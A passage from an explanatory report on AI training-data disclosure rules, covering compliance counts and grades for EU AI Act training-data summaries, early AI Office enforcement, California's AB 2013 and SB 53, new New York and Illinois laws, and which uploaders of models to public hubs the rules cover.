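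The researchers also found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the form but did not claim to be the required summary.

Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the position in August, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the December figures:

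| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack a required one | Summaries as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4 | Not counted | Not known |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

By December, each of the six large companies had published at least one summary. The timing suggests that approaching enforcement mattered more than the duty to publish, which had applied throughout. But the companies had also had more time to interpret the form, and nobody knows how many would have published without the threat of a fine.

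The share in the last column did not rise between August and December because the number of missing summaries grew about as fast as the number published. The share is a rough measure, since one summary can cover several models. Google, for instance, uses single documents for broad families of models, and it has the most models on the missing list (14 of the 46). Some of those may already have a summary that the researchers consider too broad or couldn't find.

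The count overstates compliance in other ways too. The 80 include Microsoft's Phi-1, a small model from 2023 that probably falls below the size threshold. The list of models without summaries includes none from Alibaba, Baidu or Huawei, although the lab wrote in August that it could find no summaries from them. The page also leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all released in October or November.

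Companies that disclose a lot voluntarily have not always met the legal duty. The lab found no summary from IBM or Writer, two of the top scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, though it thinks six of their models need one. The companies may have published the information elsewhere, but a copyright owner looking for the official form would not find it.

### How much do the summaries contain?

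Blankvoort and colleagues designed the grading system that the lab uses. It has 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name is present and whether the description of a data source is clear. Each check earns a mark, which the graders multiply by a weight for its importance:

score for a check = (0, 0.5 or 1) × weight

They average the results into two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether readers can find the document and understand it. These are the grades of the 64 summaries that the lab had assessed by December:

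| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

Of the 15 summaries with an A or B for transparency, 14 came from smaller companies, public bodies or open projects, and the other came from the chip company NVIDIA. Every assessed summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got a C or C+. A lack of resources isn't the obstacle for these companies, since a Polish volunteer project got a B+.

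Small developers may have had less reason to withhold information. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the form requires little detail, and got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness in the January assessment. A company that scraped much of the web has harder questions to answer, and detailed answers could help copyright owners sue it. The grades therefore partly reflect how a company got its data as well as how openly it described that data.

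A grade of C also doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The graders treat optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that disclose more than they must, so a summary could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. In the original study, one person scored each summary and another checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score it independently.

The omissions the lab describes are more informative than the grades. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which version. The archive's contents change with each collection, so a publisher can't tell whether its pages were included. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named the websites it had scraped, although the form asks for them. Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify the software that collects their data, which website owners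 need to know to block it.

Some answers don't address the question. One question on the form is whether the provider used public data, and Microsoft's answer in the Phi-4 file is that it follows the laws on personal information. According to other summaries, the company "may" filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did so for the model described.

The summaries were also hard to find, although each is supposed to accompany its model. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the lab found some of the others almost by accident.

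### Does signing the EU's code help?

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will meet the Act's duties. Signing seems to make little difference to how much a company discloses. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories documented their models only slightly better than other companies. Wan and colleagues found the same small gap in their 2025 index.

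In both studies, signatories did better mainly on information for users, such as licences and usage policies. *MÖVE* found no comparable advantage on training data, energy use or measures against bias, which are closer to what the law was meant to improve. Both studies compared companies that chose to sign with companies that did not, so the small gap may have existed before the code.

### The first enforcement steps

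The AI Office can now request documents, test models, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with annual turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The recipients included companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect those models from theft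 and what access they give outside testers.

A company that doesn't answer can expect another request, then a fine if it still refuses. In early December the AI Office was still investigating compliance with the summary rule.

The AI Office has started much faster than the FDA did with trial reporting. It wrote to over 30 companies within a month, whereas the FDA sent only 15 warning letters before 2020. Its task is easier in one respect, since far fewer companies make large AI models than run clinical trials. It has also set up channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, so it doesn't have to find every violation itself.

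The requests may already have had some effect. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company whose summary the lab could find. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published summaries too. Their transparency grades ranged from C+ to D+, so enforcement has so far done more to get summaries published than to make them detailed.

### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI for public use in the state to post a summary of their training data. The law lists 12 items for the summary, including when the developer collected the data and whether it used synthetic data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Other items cover the data's sources and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material.

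*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the original bill after companies objected that it was vague and would expose trade secrets. They changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let developers give the size of a dataset as a range, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to judge workers and applicants, but much of the software that scores people isn't generative.

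The final law has no enforcement provisions. It also has no exemption for trade secrets, which another law firm, Perkins Coie, calls unusual. Companies have protected their secrets by writing in general terms.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted statements. OpenAI's is short and lists broad kinds of sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic tried to address every item and gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues think none of the statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) likewise found no details of individual datasets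 in the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

xAI went to court instead. It sued on 29 December 2025 to block the law, arguing that California was forcing it to speak and to give its trade secrets to competitors. Several other large developers had published nothing by early 2026, according to an encyclopedia entry, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. Nobody seems to have counted the statements as systematically as the Dublin lab has counted the EU summaries, so the law has no known compliance rate.

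### Would fuller summaries be enough?

Shen and colleagues argue that both laws require the wrong kind of disclosure for some of their aims. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book can't find out from a statement that the data may include copyrighted works, and might not find out even from a good list of sources. She needs to search the dataset, or at least submit the book and get a yes or no, but neither law gives her a way to do either.

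Regulators would also struggle to verify a summary by testing the model. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the company left it out of the training data. Testing also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its data workers. The AI Office can demand internal documents, but AB 2013 gives nobody a specific power to do so.

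Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects more broadly that a list of what a dataset contains doesn't show the practices and reasoning behind the dataset. Two companies could use the same web archive but remove very different pages. The EU form does have a section on processing, but it mostly covers copyright and illegal content.

These criticisms are strongest for copyright and privacy. A vague summary can still help a business customer who only wants to know whether a developer trains on users' data, as long as the answer is true.

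### Laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes part of what companies promised at the Seoul summit a legal requirement, so a dispute like the one over whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex can now become a legal matter.

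Two similar state laws start in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors could check whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders can rarely do from published documents.

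All three laws concern severe risks from a few very large developers. They do nothing for the missing cards on Hugging Face.

### Who is covered on a public hub?

The EU's size threshold excludes most uploads. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters (weights) on two trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ operations for its 2024 model, which is six times that threshold but only 6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 0.6% of California's threshold under SB 53.

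Many uploaders start from someone else's model. Jewitt and colleagues found that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (29.6%) named a base model in their metadata, and others probably had an unnamed one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, someone who modifies a general-purpose model has to document only the data used for the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, even that duty generally applies only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For AI21's model, a third would be 2 × 10²³ operations, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

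As written, AB 2013 applies much more widely because it has no size threshold. The statute defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Perkins Coie and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* both read it that way, although Shen and colleagues write that the law covers only the original developer. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a chatbot and shares it with the public could therefore be required to provide a summary. Few hobbyists are likely to know this, and the law doesn't assign a regulator to tell them.

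| Who | EU training-data summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains a large language model | Required | Required |
| Hobbyist who fine-tunes a language model | Almost never required | Probably required |
| Company behind triage-mini, the invented model that sorts patients' messages | Not required | Not required, because the model isn't generative |
| Person who uploads only a dataset | Not required | Not required |
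| Hub that hosts other people's models | Not required | Not required |

Triage-mini might instead fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover some medical uses. But the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The required documentation is also mainly for regulators and business customers, so a patient would still learn little from it.

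Neither training-data law requires anything of people who publish only datasets, because both put the duty on whoever develops the model or system. But a model developer can describe a public dataset only as well as its creator documented it, so even an honest summary will omit where the text came from if the creator never recorded it.

A hub's obligations depend on whether it provides a model or only hosts it. Hugging Face is the provider of SmolLM3-3B and was among the first to publish a summary. Neither law requires it to request or check summaries for the roughly three million models that others have uploaded, or to remove models that lack one. Under the EU's rule, a provider that distributes a covered model through Hugging Face should also post the summary there.

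Recital 89 of the EU AI Act encourages developers of free and open-source AI components, other than general-purpose models, to use model cards and datasheets. Recitals explain a law but have no binding force of their own, so model cards remain voluntary under EU law for most of what people upload to public hubs.
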